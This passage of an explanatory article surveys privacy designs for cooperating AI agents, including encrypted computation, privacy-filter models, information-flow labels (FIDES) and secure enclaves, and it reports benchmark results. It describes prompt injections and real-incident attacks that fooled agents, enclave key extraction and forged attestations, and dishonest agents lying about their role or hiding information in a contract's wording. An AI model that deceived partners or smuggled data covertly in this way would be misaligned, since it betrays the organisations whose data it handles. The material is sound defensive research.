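Level 3 is for calculations. The agent normally works on unencrypted data, and the wrapper encrypts the answer so that only someone entitled to see every input can open it. This rule blocks questions that would reveal restricted data indirectly. For example, suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is entitled to see either figure, but which one she gets would tell her whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. She can't open the answer, because it depends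 on Charlie's salary.

The same rule would prevent the orchestra and the theatre from finding a date for the concert. A common free date depends on both diaries, and neither organisation may read both, so neither could read the result. Level 3 therefore allows approved tools that compute one function and attach a separate policy to the result. The two organisations would have to approve a tool that finds a common date and shows it to both.

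They would also have to let one agent read both diaries. AgentCrypt offers fully homomorphic encryption for data that the agent must not see.

### A free evening from encrypted diaries

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the orchestra chooses a secret odd number, say 1,001, and writes 1 for a free evening and 0 for a busy one. It encrypts this digit by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of 1,001. To decrypt the result, it divides by 1,001 and checks whether the remainder is odd, which means 1, or even, which means 0.

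On 6 May the orchestra is free, so it sends the theatre 57 × 1,001 + 6 + 1 = 57,064. It also sends an encrypted 0, which is 23 × 1,001 + 10 = 23,033. The theatre is free too, so it adds 1 to the second number and multiplies:

$$57{,}064 \times 23{,}034 = 1{,}314{,}412{,}176$$

The orchestra divides the result by 1,001 and gets a remainder of 77, which is 7 × 11. The remainder is odd, so both are free. If the theatre had been busy, it would have multiplied by 23,033, and the remainder would have been 70, which is even.

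Real schemes use far larger numbers, because the theatre could easily work out a secret as small as 1,001. The remainders grow with every multiplication, and decryption fails once they exceed the secret number. Keeping them small takes a lot of computation. The theatre must add more randomness before returning the result, or the orchestra could divide 77 by its 7 and recover the theatre's 11.

Even if all this works perfectly, the orchestra learns more than the date:

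| Evening | Orchestra | Theatre | Result | What the orchestra learns about the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 1 | 0 | 0 | It is busy |
| 5 May | 0 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| 6 May | 1 | 1 | 1 | It is free |
| 7 May | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

If the orchestra pretended to be free every evening, it would learn every evening the theatre is free. Returning a single common date, chosen at random, would reveal less, but the orchestra could repeat the request for one evening at a time, so the theatre would also have to limit the number of requests.

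Karthikeyan and colleagues accept that decrypting a result reveals its value, and recommend differential privacy where this is a problem. Adding noise, as AgentNet++ does, can make an average approximate, but musicians need the actual date.

The time needed to compute on encrypted data depends on the calculation. On a machine with four virtual processors, AgentCrypt took about 150 seconds to sort 50 encrypted numbers. The diaries should be much faster because they need one multiplication per evening, while sorting requires many comparisons. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put the overhead of cryptographic computation at two to four orders of magnitude. With that overhead, a language model running on encrypted data would take between five minutes and eight hours to produce a reply that normally takes three seconds.

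### Private in every test, but often wrong

Karthikeyan and colleagues report that AgentCrypt preserved privacy in all 914 scenarios and that the agents handled 84% of them correctly. The table shows some of the results.

| Scenario | Number | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right database | 144 | 94.5% |
| A user asks for someone else's records | 74 | 98.6% |
| Two people have similar names | 48 | 51.2% |
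| Data passes through a chain of agents | 36 | 48.2% |
| Scheduling or negotiating without revealing context | 34 | 10% |
| Attacks copied from real incidents | 12 | 0% |

The total of 914 apparently counts the same 144 ordinary scenarios four times, once for each type of error. If we count each scenario once, there are 482 scenarios, and the agents handled 70% to 73% of them correctly.

The attacks copied from real incidents fooled the agents every time, but the data stayed encrypted. The main advantage of the design is that the encryption does not depend on an agent's decision, which can be wrong. For example, an agent that checked requests for compliance blocked users who asked for another person's data but let through requests to name the person with the highest or lowest score, although its instructions described such requests as privacy violations.

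The 100% follows from the design as long as the tags are right. Karthikeyan and colleagues removed tags from some cells and sent 120 queries about them, and the system stopped each time without returning data. A wrong tag is more dangerous than a missing one. If someone at the orchestra marks the auditions as public, AgentCrypt will show them to everyone. The benchmark used synthetic databases with policies written by people, so it doesn't measure how often an organisation would make such mistakes.

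### A filter that sees everyone's data

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems*, move the decision about what to share to a second language model, a privacy agent that runs on a trusted server. Each working agent describes its role, and the privacy agent sends it only the parts of a user's profile relevant to that role. The privacy agent also filters the intermediate answers that the working agents exchange. If a delivery agent unexpectedly needs a home address, the system can ask the user.

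The design is named after federated learning, but its server holds the combined memories of all the agents. The orchestra and the theatre would have to hand over their diaries and trust whoever runs the server. A dishonest agent could presumably also get more data by lying about its role.

Shi and colleagues tested three working agents with 25 invented user profiles in finance and medicine. Without the filter, the agents refused between 4% and 24% of questions about data they should have withheld, depending on the model. The filter raised this to between 56% and 98%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by at most about two percentage points.

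The result depends heavily on which model does the filtering. When the working agents ran on OpenAI's o1 but the filter ran on the weaker Gemini 1.5, the score fell from 97.6% to 58.7%. Newer models would probably do better, but this filter, like RECONS, can protect only what it recognises as private. A language model also wrote the labels that defined who was entitled to what, so the scores don't show whether users would agree with those labels.

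### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan freely but checks each tool call before it runs. Each piece of data has two labels. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source. Anything the model derives from several pieces gets the strictest combination of their labels. An ordinary program compares these labels with written rules and blocks any call that breaks the rules.

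Suppose the theatre offers its hall for €6,000 and a rival concert hall asks €5,500. Once the orchestra's agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its next message are

$$\{\text{orchestra, theatre}\} \cap \{\text{orchestra, concert hall}\} = \{\text{orchestra}\}$$

The agent can't tell the theatre about the lower offer or even send it a thank-you note. Researchers call this label creep. FIDES reduces it by storing a restricted email in a variable, which the agent can pass on without reading. A second model with no tools can answer narrow questions about the contents. If that model can answer only yes or no to "Is 6 May still available?", a malicious email can influence the agent by at most one bit.

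Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. Prompt injections succeeded 152 times against a basic GPT-4o agent without rules. With the rules, none succeeded after the researchers excluded cases that the benchmark misjudged. The table shows how much the rules reduced task completion without attacks.

| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
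|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

A better model helps. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, because o1 was better at using the variables.

The orchestra would have to trust the people who assign the labels and the program that checks them. FIDES also doesn't stop an observer from inferring information from the agent's choice of tools or the timing and length of its messages. If the agent reads a confidential offer and then books 80 hotel rooms in Leeds, the hotel can guess where the orchestra will play.

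Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats any unlabelled tool as trusted and public, so forgetting a label removes the protection. AgentCrypt instead stops if a tag is missing. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

Labels can also travel between systems. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes, built with GitHub, that attach labels to the metadata of MCP messages. Software that doesn't support the labels can still use the messages, so the orchestra could send a label to the theatre but couldn't make the theatre's agent enforce it. *SafeFlow* (2026) carries labels along messages between agents and does not let a model remove a label by arguing that the data is harmless. Only a written rule can release the data, and only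 if the task needs it and the recipient is authorised.

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread through teams of agents, without a language model. Each task had 20 tool calls, and no rule could remove a label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share of calls under a sensitive label by about five percentage points, compared with direct contact between the agents. The coordinator adds to the spread because every agent that forwards restricted data becomes restricted itself.

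This conflicts with the advice from the MAMA tests to use sparse networks because they keep secrets away from distant attackers. With labels, more direct connections leave agents freer to work but give the operator more to monitor. Even the best layout could not prevent label creep, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need rules for removing labels. For example, the orchestra might let its agent tell the theatre "yes" or "no" after reading both offers, although a "no" could suggest that the orchestra has a better offer.

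### Meeting inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, would let the two agents exchange information more freely. It is a protected part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so even the computer's operator should not be able to read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running, which each partner can check before sending any data.

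*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such an environment to sell inventions. An inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but the buyer may then use it without paying. In the proposed design, both sides' agents run inside the hardware, where the buyer's agent can examine the invention. If they agree, the program releases the invention and the payment. Otherwise it deletes everything. The orchestra's and the theatre's agents could compare their diaries in the same way and release only the date.

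This takes much less computation than calculating on encrypted data. *AgenTEE* (2026) runs the parts of an agent in separate protected environments on Arm hardware, with less than 5.15% overhead. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection covers the prompts, the generated text and the model's weights, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). External tools remain outside this protection, so if the orchestra's agent uses an online map to look up the distance to the theatre, the map service receives the query. Forough and colleagues found no established framework that protects a chain of agents from end to end.

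The partners must trust the chip maker, the program inside and whoever has access to the machine. In 2025, researchers with access to the machines extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems by placing a small device between the processor and its memory, in an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can also obtain attestation keys and use them to run AI workloads without the protection that Nvidia's chips should provide. A partner could then receive a valid attestation from an unprotected machine.

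The attack requires physical access to the machine. The attacker must also control the core of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The theatre would have this access and control if it hosted the meeting. An independent host would be safer, but the orchestra would still have to trust it. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness, according to SC Media.

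Stephenson and colleagues expect some breaches and suggest dividing a secret among several providers, so that at least $k$ of them must collude to read it. If the chance of catching each one is $p$ and the penalty is $C$, their formula says that cheating doesn't pay as long as the secret's value $\omega$ satisfies

$$\omega \le \frac{k\,(1-(1-p)^k)}{(1-p)^k}\,C$$

With three colluding providers, a 50% chance of catching each and a penalty of €1 million, the limit is €21 million. If the chance is 10%, the limit falls to about €1.1 million. The lower figure could be more realistic, because a provider that can forge attestations may be hard to catch. The paper's derivation is also inconsistent, because the step before this formula uses $p^k$ as the chance of detection, which would put the first limit at about €430,000.

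Agents must also recognise when their environment is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models play an inventor's agent in 2,000 simulated runs, none of which used real secure hardware. The researchers scored how much of the invention each agent revealed on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in a secure environment | 0.30 |
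| It is in one (claim without proof) | 0.45 |
| The same claim, and the hardware check passed | 0.47 |
| The same claim, but the hardware check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more cautious after a failed attestation check, but a passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much as it did after the unproven claim alone, while GPT-4o revealed 71% less. The unproven claim raised average disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest partner could benefit just by making it. It would be safer for an ordinary program to verify the attestation and withhold the diary until the check passes.

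### Work that doesn't fit a formula

Each of these designs needs someone to decide in advance who may learn what. In AgentCrypt, this is the person who tags the database, and in FIDES, it is the developer who labels the tools and writes the rules. Secure hardware needs a program that specifies what may leave it.

Choosing a free date is simple, but the orchestra and the theatre also have to agree on a programme, a fee and who pays if the soloist falls ill. Nobody can write a function in advance that takes two diaries and two budgets and returns a good contract. AgentCrypt's agents handled this kind of work badly, scoring 10% on scheduling and negotiation, even though the encryption protected the data.

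Secure hardware works better here because the agents can discuss anything inside it. But the resulting contract is free text and could mention the auditions, and a dishonest agent could hide information in its wording. The partners could limit such leaks by releasing only a fixed form, like the food bank's. They could also use an encrypted calculation to find the date and give the agents negotiating the contract no access to the diaries.

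None of these methods hides the fact that the orchestra and the theatre are in contact. To keep that secret, the two organisations would also have to disguise their network traffic.
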